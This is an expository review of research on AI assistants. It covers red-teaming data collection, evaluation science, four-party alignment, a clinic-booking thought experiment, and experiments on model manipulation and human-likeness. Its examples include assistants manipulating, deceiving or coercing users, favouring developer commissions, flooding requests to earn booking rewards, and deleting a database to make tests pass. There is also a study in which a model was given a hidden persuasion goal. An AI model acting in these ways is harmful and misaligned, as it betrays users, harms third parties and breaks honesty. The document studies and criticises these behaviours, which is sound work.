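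The trigger for arbitration has a weakness. A four-point scale has no middle, so annotators who gave ratings of two and three presumably disagreed about whether the model broke the rule. Their ratings were only one point apart, so their conversation never went to an arbitrator.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences between annotators as an end in itself, which is what the German word means. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and error explained less than a quarter of those cases. They also accept that some decisions need one answer, which reduces the conflict with STAR. Their example is courts, which issue a single ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. STAR's practice of keeping every rating and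 explanation resembles this, provided that the people who act on the final rating also read the explanations.

To see whether the instructions had worked, the researchers compared STAR's conversations with two earlier collections of attacks, one from Anthropic and one from an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They used software to group all the conversations into 20 themes by similarity of meaning. STAR's most common themes were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, as the researchers intended, whereas Anthropic's were malicious requests, sexually explicit stories and crime. This is good evidence that a company can steer testers towards the harms it wants to examine.

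The researchers also claim that STAR covered its area with little clustering, but they base this on visual inspection of the map, and their own counts give it weaker support. The three largest themes held 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. This comparison is crude, because the themes differ in breadth and STAR targeted particular harms. It does suggest that the instructions were better at controlling where the attacks went than at spreading them out.

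The map also included conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30% of these were requests for advice or recommendations, compared with just over 1% of STAR's conversations. A further 13% concerned images or software, which STAR's testers did not cover. STAR tests for violations of a policy, but many users had run into other problems. A company that used only STAR could learn a lot about hate speech but almost nothing about bad advice. It would also learn little about how ordinary people react to the answers, because STAR's participants were there to attack the model or grade it.

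### Proposals for an evaluation science

The 2025 paper *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* argues that AI testing is not yet a science. A science would need testable theories, instruments that give consistent results and apply beyond the laboratory, and steady improvement of both. Its ten authors, who came from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, draw three lessons from the history of fields such as medicine and transport.

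The best known AI tests are benchmarks, which companies use in marketing and governments cite in policy. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to replace broad claims about a system's "general intelligence" with measures of particular tasks in realistic settings. Their early examples of learning from real use are Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models while protecting their privacy, and WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real users.

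They also want evaluators to keep revising what they measure. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers, which led to driving lessons, licences and laws against drink-driving. When deaths kept rising, attention turned to the design of cars and their "crashworthiness", which at first meant how well they protected the people inside. European rules later extended it to pedestrians and cyclists. An evaluator of chatbots might likewise begin by counting false answers and later find that she should also count true answers that users misunderstand.

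Good tests also need institutions to run and enforce them. In 1966 the United States passed a vehicle safety law that led to a national agency with the power to set and monitor standards. By one official estimate, improvements in vehicle safety saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues want more investment in shared testing tools and more openness from companies. They think even documents can change developers' behaviour. Model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's properties, include a section on performance for different groups, and developers who had to fill it in began to test for this more often.

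A serious objection to the comparison with cars and medicines, which the group had partly set out in 2023, is that many developers of generative AI aim to build a system for almost any purpose. An evaluator can test a car because she knows it is for driving on roads, and a medicine because its maker says which illness it treats. Measuring a generative AI system's real-world performance also requires a particular setting, but such a general system has no defined set of users or uses. The 2025 paper lists this open-endedness among the special difficulties of AI, along with the fact that the same question can produce different answers.

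Its authors reply that evaluators could start with the riskiest settings, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable people. The 2023 paper adds a technique from product design: the evaluator maps the steps a user would take to reach a goal and looks for danger at each one. This is a workable way to begin. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes, for example, could have evaluators test that task with its own staff and learn something useful.

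Testing a model in a particular use establishes less about its safety than the public might expect. Evidence that a model summarises notes safely in a hospital does not show that it is safe for a teenager who asks it about dieting. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, because doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for an illness that its maker never tested it on. But the doctor has normally weighed the risk for that patient, and health workers report side effects to a public database. Someone who uses a general chatbot at home usually has no such adviser, and the company may never learn what happened afterwards. Testing particular uses is still worthwhile, but an evaluator who has tested ten of them has no scientific basis for calling the whole system safe.

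## AI assistants and the four parties whose interests they must balance

A hospital testing a summarising tool knows what the tool is for and who will use it. An assistant that reads a woman's email, keeps her calendar and pays her bills has a much wider job, and what benefits her may harm someone else. In their 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues ask whose interests such an assistant should serve, and how far.

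The report has six parts. The four between the introduction and the conclusion cover the technology, alignment and safety, the relationship between an assistant and its user, and effects on society such as access, jobs and the environment. Gabriel and colleagues picture assistants that help people understand a subject, create things, carry out everyday plans or pursue lifelong goals. They wrote the report before such products became common because they thought that, by the time anyone could be sure of the effects, it would be too late to change much. They acknowledge that, as a result, subject experts did most of the writing and the people whom assistants will affect had little direct say.

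### The definition

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an agent that plans and carries out actions for a user. In their definition, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them autonomously to reach a goal. The assistant has a natural language interface, so it can ask questions and reply as well as take instructions. It may work in one domain, such as travel or programming, or in several. To act in line with the user's expectations, it has to either avoid methods that would surprise her or check with her before using them.

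The "user" can be one person, a family that shares an assistant, or anyone who contacts a company's customer service app.

Gabriel and colleagues define assistants by their function, meaning what the designers intend them to do. Under this definition, a program that sends an email its user never wanted is still an assistant, but one that has malfunctioned. It would not count as an assistant if the definition required the ability to meet the user's expectations. They also left out any moral condition, because people disagree about what assistants ought to do. A program that writes and sends fraudulent emails for a scammer is therefore an assistant too.

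A traditional search engine does not meet the definition of an AI assistant. People can type questions into it in plain English, but it returns a list of pages and leaves them to choose and act. It resembles the translators and calculators that Gabriel and colleagues call tools, which do a task in a predetermined way. If the search engine could also compare flights, ask which airport the user preferred and buy the ticket, it would be an assistant, even if it kept the same name and web address.

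A chatbot is harder to classify, because Gabriel and colleagues count gathering information as an action. In their example of a restaurant booking, the assistant asks the user what food she likes, checks her calendar, searches the web, offers her options and fills in the booking form. A chatbot that searches several websites before it answers arguably meets the definition, while one that answers only from its training probably does not. Gabriel and colleagues include Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, among their early examples, so they apply the definition generously.

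A coding agent fits the definition best. A programmer asks it to fix a bug, and it reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again. It qualifies even though it works only on software. The condition about expectations is useful here, because an agent that deleted a database to make a test pass would have followed its instructions but failed as an assistant. Some coding agents divide a job among other agents, which also take instructions in ordinary language and carry out sequences of actions, but get their instructions from a program. If the programmer is their user, she may not know they exist, in which case she has no expectations for them to meet.

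### Gabriel's argument from disagreement

The report bases its account of a good assistant on an argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which begins with the premise that nobody can align an AI system without choosing values. Letting a system learn from what people do does not avoid this choice, as some researchers hoped it would, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave cruelly. Even perfect knowledge of what people do would not establish what they ought to do.

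He then considers goals that seem to need no choice of values, and finds a problem with each:

- **Instructions.** A system may follow them too literally. An agent trained to get a high score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
- **Intentions.** A user may intend to hurt someone.
- **Preferences shown in behaviour.** An addict's choices harm him, and people who have always had little may have learned to want little.
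- **Interests.** Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle him to steal.

Gabriel concludes that AI needs principles that leave room for the user's directions but also limit them. The training method may make some principles easier to build in than others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the greatest total happiness. Teaching a system to respect a right that no amount of happiness can outweigh may be harder with this method.

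The next premise is that people reasonably disagree about values. Gabriel doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters could not count on evidence and reasoning to convince everyone else. He takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it the fact of reasonable pluralism. A developer who built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore be imposing it on people with reasonable grounds to reject it.

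Gabriel asks which principles people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than which moral theory is true. They may accept the principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because rights reduce suffering.

He suggests three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for existing agreement, as in human rights law or published codes of AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues (2019) studied 84 AI ethics documents and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed on what the words meant, companies had written the largest share, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. The second is to combine people's views, for example by voting. This can give principles legitimacy, but somebody must first decide who votes and how, and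 economists have proved that no method of combining rankings meets every reasonable condition. The third is to ask what people would choose if they did not know how the choice would affect them.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that people are free and equal, since people disagree about that too. Someone who believes that religious authorities should settle moral questions may not regard a vote as fair. Gabriel can reply that he needs agreement only on principles for AI, not on how to live. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices. A process that relies on people's endorsement could lead to the same result.

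### Four-party alignment

Discussions of alignment had mostly concerned one machine and one person or group. In the 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues describe a "tetradic" relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks for help and in the way she expects. It is aligned overall only if it does not disproportionately favour one party at another's expense.

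*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* assumes that the assistant has no interests that matter morally. The assistant is still one of the four parties because it may pursue a goal that nobody wanted it to have. The table shows the eight failures the report lists, with invented cases.

| Who gains | Who loses | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | An assistant trained to complete as many tasks as possible talks its user into a simpler holiday than she wanted. |
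| Assistant | Society | An assistant told to get signatures for a petition persuades its user to spread a false rumour that will attract them. |
| User | Society | A student's assistant reserves every library copy of a textbook the whole class needs. |
| Developer | User | A shopping assistant recommends the shop that pays its developer a commission, although another is cheaper. |
| Developer | Society | To beat a rival, a company releases an assistant that it has barely tested, and hospitals and banks have to deal with the mistakes. |
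| Society | User | An assistant sends all its user's private messages to the police in the name of national security. |
| Nobody | User | A fault destroys the only copy of a user's tax records. |
| Nobody | Society | An assistant rejects good job applicants from one ethnic group, and the employers gain nothing from it. |

The list doesn't include favouring the user at the developer's expense. If strong privacy protection deprives a company of valuable data, Gabriel and colleagues consider this a commercial problem and not necessarily a moral one, which is to their credit, since most of them worked for such a company. But a user who tricks an assistant into giving away a paid service has wronged the developer, and none of the eight entries clearly covers that.

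The main alternative Gabriel and colleagues discuss is the principle that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless (Askell et al., 2021). They think it has worked well for chatbots but gives too little guidance when people's interests conflict. For example, an honest answer to a user's question about her neighbour might reveal his illness. They doubt that an assistant should simply weigh her curiosity against his embarrassment, because he may have a right to privacy that rules out such a comparison.

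### Booking a scarce appointment

Suppose a clinic offers 20 appointments every Monday morning. One hundred patients each send one request through its website. The software picks requests at random and gives no patient more than one appointment, so each patient has a 20% chance of getting one.

One of the patients, Hana, has a rash. She tells her assistant to get her an appointment whatever it takes, and it sends 50 requests in the first second. That makes 149 requests in all, so Hana is almost certain to get an appointment. The other 99 patients compete for the remaining 19 appointments, and their chances fall from 20% to about 19%. None of them is likely to notice. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants may favour their users over other people, especially when the harm is spread thinly over many of them.

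Hana got the benefit she asked for, but perhaps not in the way she expected, because she may have imagined a quick click at eight o'clock. Under the report's definition, the assistant should have checked with her. But if it had checked and she had agreed, it would have been aligned with her and the other patients would have been no better off.

For them, the assistant has only moved an appointment from one person to another, and the person who misses out may have chest pains. The clinic also has to handle the extra requests. The developer gains if Hana recommends the assistant to her friends and pays none of the clinic's costs, so the same booking may benefit both the user and the developer while harming society. The assistant may also be serving its own goal if its training rewarded completed bookings, because sending 50 requests is a good way to earn that reward.

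An assistant that refused to book anything for Hana until every sicker patient had an appointment would overcorrect, favouring society at her expense. Gabriel and colleagues accept that an assistant may be somewhat partial to its user, as a human assistant would be. Hana's assistant could help her without cheating anyone by sending one request promptly, looking for other clinics and warning her if her symptoms needed urgent care.

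To explain why one request is fair and 50 are unfair, Gabriel and colleagues would look to principles that suit the setting and that society has reached through fair deliberation, including laws, norms and ethical standards. Here the relevant norm is probably one request per patient. But the clinic may never have written it down, because few people would sit and send 50. The assistant would then have to recognise an unwritten rule.

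### Many assistants at once

If Hana's assistant can do this, so can everyone else's. The table shows her chance of an appointment.

| | Other patients' assistants send one request each | Other patients' assistants send 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Hana's assistant sends one request | 20% | Less than 1% |
| Hana's assistant sends 50 requests | Almost 100% | 20% |

Whatever the others do, Hana does better if her assistant sends 50 requests, and the same is true for each of them. But if they all do it, everyone's chance is 20% again, and the clinic receives 5,000 requests instead of 100, so its website may fail. Gabriel and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective-action problem. Each assistant may be serving its own user well by sending more requests, but everyone would be better off if all the assistants held back.

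People already face such problems without AI, but assistants could make them more common by removing some of the ordinary restraints. Boredom or shame can stop a person from making the same request many times, but an assistant can easily keep sending it.

Unequal access makes matters worse. Suppose that 80 of the patients have assistants that send 50 requests each, and the other 20 send one request each by hand. Each patient with an assistant has about a 25% chance of getting an appointment, and each patient without one has less than a 1% chance. The clinic still fills all 20 appointments, so a manager who checked only the number of patients seen would find nothing wrong. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to design assistants with both non-users and different kinds of users in mind. Having an assistant may not be enough if it works poorly in the owner's language.

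Better coordination could also help the patients. If one patient could easily come on Thursday and another only on Monday, their assistants might arrange a swap that the two strangers would not have found themselves. Gabriel and colleagues expect that cooperative assistants could find such common ground. The assistants would have to share information about their users, perhaps including their illnesses, and the report also raises the unsettled question of what one assistant may disclose to another.

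A single developer cannot solve the problem of flooding. If it forbids its assistants to send more than one request, its customers lose appointments to the customers of a company that allows it. Developers are therefore tempted to allow flooding, just as patients are tempted to do it. The clinic could solve the problem much more easily by accepting only one request per patient number. This supports the report's conclusion that large numbers of assistants will probably require changes in policy as well as in the technology.

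### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Hana might defend her assistant's 50 requests because they got her an appointment. She might judge them differently if she did not know whether she would be the patient with the assistant or the one with chest pains. Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, so that nobody could tailor the principles to suit themselves. He predicted that they would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

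Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from the 2,101 who correctly answered questions about the rules. Each participant joined a group of four and harvested trees for a cash bonus. Each group member had a separate field, some with many trees and some with few, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest.

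Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, which could either help the players who started with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. People in one group learned which field they had before choosing, and people in the other group, behind the veil, learned it afterwards. The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people who would now lose by sticking to it.

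The table gives the results as odds ratios, with the range of plausible values in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did so.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Choosing to help the worst off | Keeping a principle against self-interest |
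|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a screen to harvest trees | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Charts and the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

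The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect, because the first and fourth have very wide ranges. The researchers had also registered their plans for the two large studies in advance. In study 2, 66% of the people who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil kept that principle when it no longer suited them, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. People who had chosen the largest total harvest were much less likely to keep their principle, and the veil made little difference to them (29% against 33%).

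Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works by making people think about fairness. When asked to explain their choices, people behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often. In study 1, these mentions predicted the choice far better than attitudes to risk or political views did. But participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged players will naturally call the choice fair. The last two studies fit the explanation less well. In study 4 the veil changed people's choices without significantly increasing talk of fairness, and in study 5 it increased talk of fairness without significantly changing their choices. Both studies were small, so chance may explain some of this.

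The experiments have other limits. The participants all lived in the United Kingdom. In every study except the fourth, they believed they were playing with three other people, but those players were programs. The round in which participants could change their minds was hypothetical, and in study 3 the researchers left 421 of the 707 analysed participants out of that part because their harvests did not match the advantage of their fields. Participants could choose between only two principles, though some earlier experiments found support for a mixture that guarantees a minimum for the worst off and then maximises the total. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that the study was "only a part of the puzzle" and that how to run a fair and inclusive process was still an open question.

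The results are hard to apply to Hana, mainly because the assistant in the game served the whole group. An assistant that always helped the worst off would give her appointment to a sicker patient, and she would have little reason to keep using it. Gabriel anticipated this in 2020, writing that people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and for AI in public services. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how a clinic should program its booking software than about how Hana's assistant should behave. They do suggest that people can choose a principle without favouring themselves, and that many will stand by it later.

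### Weighing the claims

An assistant is misaligned when it "disproportionately" favours one party, but the four-party scheme has no measure of proportion. Two developers could therefore agree on all eight failures and still disagree about whether Hana's assistant may send two requests. Gabriel and colleagues think that intuition will often be enough, and that society's principles should decide the other cases. But principles can also conflict, and Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how to apply them in a particular case. He cites research on training data made by people comparing a model's answers, which found that the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial portion of the comparisons.

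One proposal for the clinic comes from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. According to AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The recommendation in the talk's subtitle is to add randomness to automated decisions. The clinic could give everyone with a claim some chance by running a lottery in which a patient with chest pains had ten tickets and Hana had one. But a doctor would still have to decide whether chest pains deserved ten tickets or five.

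The scheme is more useful for finding a problem than for settling it. Going through the four parties would lead a developer to consider the other 99 patients, whom they would miss if they asked only whether Hana was satisfied. A formula would not obviously be better. Gabriel and colleagues argue that proportion is not simply a matter of adding up claims, because some claims are rights.

In a later talk at Oxford, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argued that accounts of alignment based on users' intentions, or on being helpful, honest and harmless, overlook the need to justify an AI system to the people its actions affect. In his view, alignment means following principles that come from a fair process. He and Geoff Keeling, a co-author of the report's chapter on value alignment, published a paper under the same title in 2025.

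An agent that acts every few seconds cannot hold a public consultation before each action. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin consider a theory that might help, called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that the right principles are those that people could agree on, and "resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and computing power. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI and help it reason efficiently about moral questions. Hana's assistant might then consider whether the other patients could accept 50 requests, without consulting them. That would probably stop the flooding, but it would help less in closer cases, where the patients would disagree.

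### The developer as party and judge

The developer is one of the four parties, but it also writes the rules the assistant follows and chooses the training data and the tests. It decides what the assistant is for, which under the report's definition determines what counts as a malfunction. If a company's shopping assistant favours shops that pay commission, the same company decides whether this is disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the principles used in training are often not transparent and come partly from developers' private decisions, and they expect the public to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?"

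Published principles would only partly answer that question, because people still have to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who judge a model's answers to judges in court, who also have to interpret abstract principles and resolve conflicts between them. It proposes ways to measure how much discretion annotators have and applies them to two public collections of human judgements. It concludes that current methods allow too much discretion with too little scrutiny, which risks "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical behaviour.

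It is also uncertain whether Rawls's ideas apply to companies. He meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and philosophers disagree about what that includes. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some limit it to institutions with legal power to coerce people, which would exclude private corporations. For assistants, Gabriel and colleagues reasonably answer that a technology many people depend on for work, information and public services needs public justification whoever owns it. But a company can accept that argument and still decide for itself when it has provided enough justification.

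The report recommends regulation and involving other people through public deliberation, representative samples of society and panels of the communities most affected. These could take some decisions away from the developer if it has to follow the results. If the company chooses the participants, writes the questions and may ignore the answers, it still makes the decisions itself.

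## Manipulation, human-likeness and trust in AI assistants

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish several ways an AI assistant can influence its user in their 2024 report, because some leave the decision with the user and others take it away. For example, a shopping assistant that favours shops paying its developer a commission could give its user good reasons to buy from them, flatter her, lie about what other shops have in stock, or refuse to place any other order.

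### Four kinds of influence

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by appealing to her reason, for example by giving her evidence. Manipulation typically gets around her reasoning by misrepresenting information or playing on her biases. Deception aims to make her believe something false. Coercion makes her act against her will or leaves her no acceptable alternative. Gabriel and colleagues add a fifth kind of influence, exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, as when an online casino offers free bets to gambling addicts who are about to leave. They don't claim that the kinds exclude one another, and they leave open whether deception is a form of manipulation.

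Suppose Marta asks an assistant to help her exercise more. The first two cases in the table follow the report's examples, and the other two are invented.

| What the assistant does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| It explains that exercise would be good for her heart. | Rational persuasion |
| It tells her to keep working out so that she will be "date ready", and leaves out the risks of overtraining. | Manipulation |
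| It says that her watch has detected a heart problem, knowing that the watch has not. | Deception |
| It locks her bank account until she has walked 10,000 steps. | Coercion |

Nagging is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant reminds Marta 15 times a day that a walk would do her good. The reminders are true and she can switch them off, so the assistant neither deceives nor coerces her. But the fifteenth reminder gives her no new reason to walk. If she goes out only to make the messages stop, she is responding to pressure rather than to a reason. The report lists emotional pressure among the ways an assistant could get around a user's judgement.

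Much depends on who chose the number of reminders. If Marta knows that she ignores the first few and asks for 15, she is using the assistant to carry out her own decision. Gabriel and colleagues find it plausible that assistants may use prompts like these to help people reach long-term goals, including fitness. If the developer chose 15 because frequent messages keep customers opening the app, the messages serve the company, and Marta probably doesn't know it. Gabriel and colleagues would have an evaluator consider, among other things, the influencer's intent, how open the method is and how the benefits are divided.

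Deception raises a different problem, because a language model can state falsehoods without any plan to mislead. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend someone to believe a falsehood, but add that an assistant built to satisfy its user may mislead her anyway. Even without observing the assistant's intentions, an evaluator could check whether its false claims about exercise appear at random or mainly when they would get Marta to work out.

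Gabriel and colleagues accept that the limits of coercion are vague. Locking a bank account is clearly coercive, while withholding a small voucher isn't. If Marta's insurer raised her premium after every week without exercise, whether that was coercive would depend on the size of the increase and whether she could afford to leave.

These labels alone don't determine whether the influence is wrong. For example, the assistant could use good arguments to persuade Marta to train for a marathon that ruins her knees.

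### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI (2024)*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, focuses on harm from the process of influence rather than its outcome. If the "date ready" message pushes Marta to train until she injures herself, the injury is an outcome harm. The process harm is that the message influenced her through her insecurity rather than her judgement, and she would have suffered that harm even if she had ended up fitter and happier.

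Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on that distinction. They count an outcome harm only when manipulation changes what someone believes or does and the change is bad for that person. A process harm requires neither condition, so every attempt at manipulation involves one. Their view is stricter than that of the 2024 report, which did not define manipulation as wrong.

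Akbulut and colleagues have practical reasons for counting a manipulative message as a harm even when the recipient laughs at it, as Marta does. Such a message may have wronged her without harming her. But before release, a developer can examine a model's messages and cannot yet see their effects in the world. Manipulative messages might also predict harmful outcomes, and then counting them would be an easier alternative to experiments on people. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to.

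### The 2026 experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested that prediction with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). They ran nine experiments, covering three subjects in each country. Google had already published some of the results in its safety documents for the model.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read information cards, while the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

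In one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant towards a particular side and told it not to invent information or deceive. In the other group, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again, and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a cash bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

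An opinion "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint towards the side that the cards or the model favoured. It "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the remaining distance, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. Each table cell gives three percentages, calculated from the study's counts, for people who read the cards, people whose model had only a hidden goal, and people whose model had instructions to manipulate.

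| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | 47, 55, 56 | 17, 42, 49 | 58, 50, 59 |
| Opinion flipped | 31, 46, 49 | 35, 62, 65 | 46, 41, 55 |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 34, 39, 40 | 17, 19, 20 | 20, 21, 21 |
| Gave up bonus money | 12, 15, 15 | 52, 60, 62 | 10, 10, 11 |

In policy and finance, the model changed more opinions than the cards did, which shows that talking to a one-sided model can sway people more than reading one-sided text. This is only weak evidence about manipulation, because the chat and the cards differed in many other ways. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly call the measure "persuasive efficacy". It also counts every move towards the model's side, including those that wouldn't harm the participant, such as a switch to the safe fund.

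The better test of manipulation compares the two groups that chatted. The instructions to manipulate made a statistically significant difference to three of the 12 outcomes. These were the strengthening of opinions in finance and both opinion measures in health. The instructions made no statistically significant difference to what people did.

Public policy was the only subject on which the researchers both counted the model's manipulative techniques and measured its effect on people. They looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups, so the frequency of the techniques did not predict the model's effect on people.

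Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it appealed to their fear or guilt, and more likely to if it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have used fear mostly when a participant was already resisting, which would make appeals to fear look less effective than they are.

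The count is also unreliable. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. In a small further check, its agreement with experts scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Errors of this size would make any real link between techniques and effects harder to detect, so a more reliable count might still predict effects.

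The finding that the model was most effective in finance needs similar care. The manipulative version's odds of strengthening an opinion there were 4.76 times those of the cards, the largest effect in the study. But the finance cards were unusually weak, strengthening only 17% of opinions, compared with 58% for the health cards. The manipulative model strengthened a smaller share of opinions in finance than in health. The evidence for finance is stronger for flipped opinions, because the model flipped a larger share there than in either of the other two subjects.

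On health topics, the model given only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their opinions. A developer who tested only in the UK, or measured only opinions, would have missed this.

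### Why people treat assistants as human

The 2024 report treats human-likeness as one route to undue influence. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that may not have them, and Gabriel and colleagues describe it as largely involuntary. People know more about people than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to explain unfamiliar behaviour. They also anthropomorphise because they want company. In one experiment the report cites, participants whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw robots as more human.

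Developers deliberately give assistants some human-like features, such as a name, a voice or a typing icon. Others come from the training text. According to research cited in the report, a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain remarks that would make a machine seem human, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Developers may therefore have to remove human-like behaviour they did not intend.

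Gabriel and colleagues worry about what follows when people respond to human-like features with trust and attachment, though they don't consider the features harmful in themselves. A user may tell an assistant things she would otherwise tell only a close friend, without thinking about the company that stores them. Some users of companion chatbots feel guilty when they cannot meet the chatbot's supposed needs. Even with simpler voice assistants, people who joked and chatted with theirs were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one.

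### Testing for human-likeness

According to the 2024 report, few tests of anthropomorphic behaviour existed. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. It covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have feelings or other inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

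The researchers wrote 120 opening remarks, such as a question about what the model had enjoyed as a child. They adapted each one to eight situations drawn from friendship, life coaching, career advice and everyday planning, which gave 960 openings. A language model then simulated the user for five turns of conversation. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024, and each produced 4,800 replies. Three language models judged the replies, and a behaviour counted as present when two of the three agreed. The researchers counted words like "I" directly.

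All four systems behaved similarly. In each, more than half of the replies used the first person, and more than half validated the user, for example by approving of their feelings. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. Once a system had shown one human-like behaviour, its next reply was more likely to contain another.

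To check whether the test measured something people notice, the researchers recruited 1,101 adults to talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They told one version of the model to act very human-like and the other to avoid doing so. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Participants also wrote short descriptions of the chatbot, and a program scored how strongly the wording implied a person. The wording of a typical description was four times as likely to imply a human as a non-human for the first version, and three times as likely for the second.

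In this case the test of the model did predict an effect on people, but the link was a direct one, from human-like behaviour to the impression of human-likeness. The manipulation experiments tested a less direct link, from a model's choice of words to a change in someone's opinions or spending. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared two deliberately different versions of one model, so their result doesn't show that users would notice the much smaller differences between rival products. They did not measure whether participants trusted the human-like version more, shared more with it or came to depend on it.

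The simulated user is a further reason for caution. Human raters scored it 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.47 for the systems it was talking to. But in simulated conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when instructed to manipulate, about twice the rate with real participants. They attributed the gap to differences in how real and simulated people behave. Simulated conversations are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

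### Trust in ability and trust in motives

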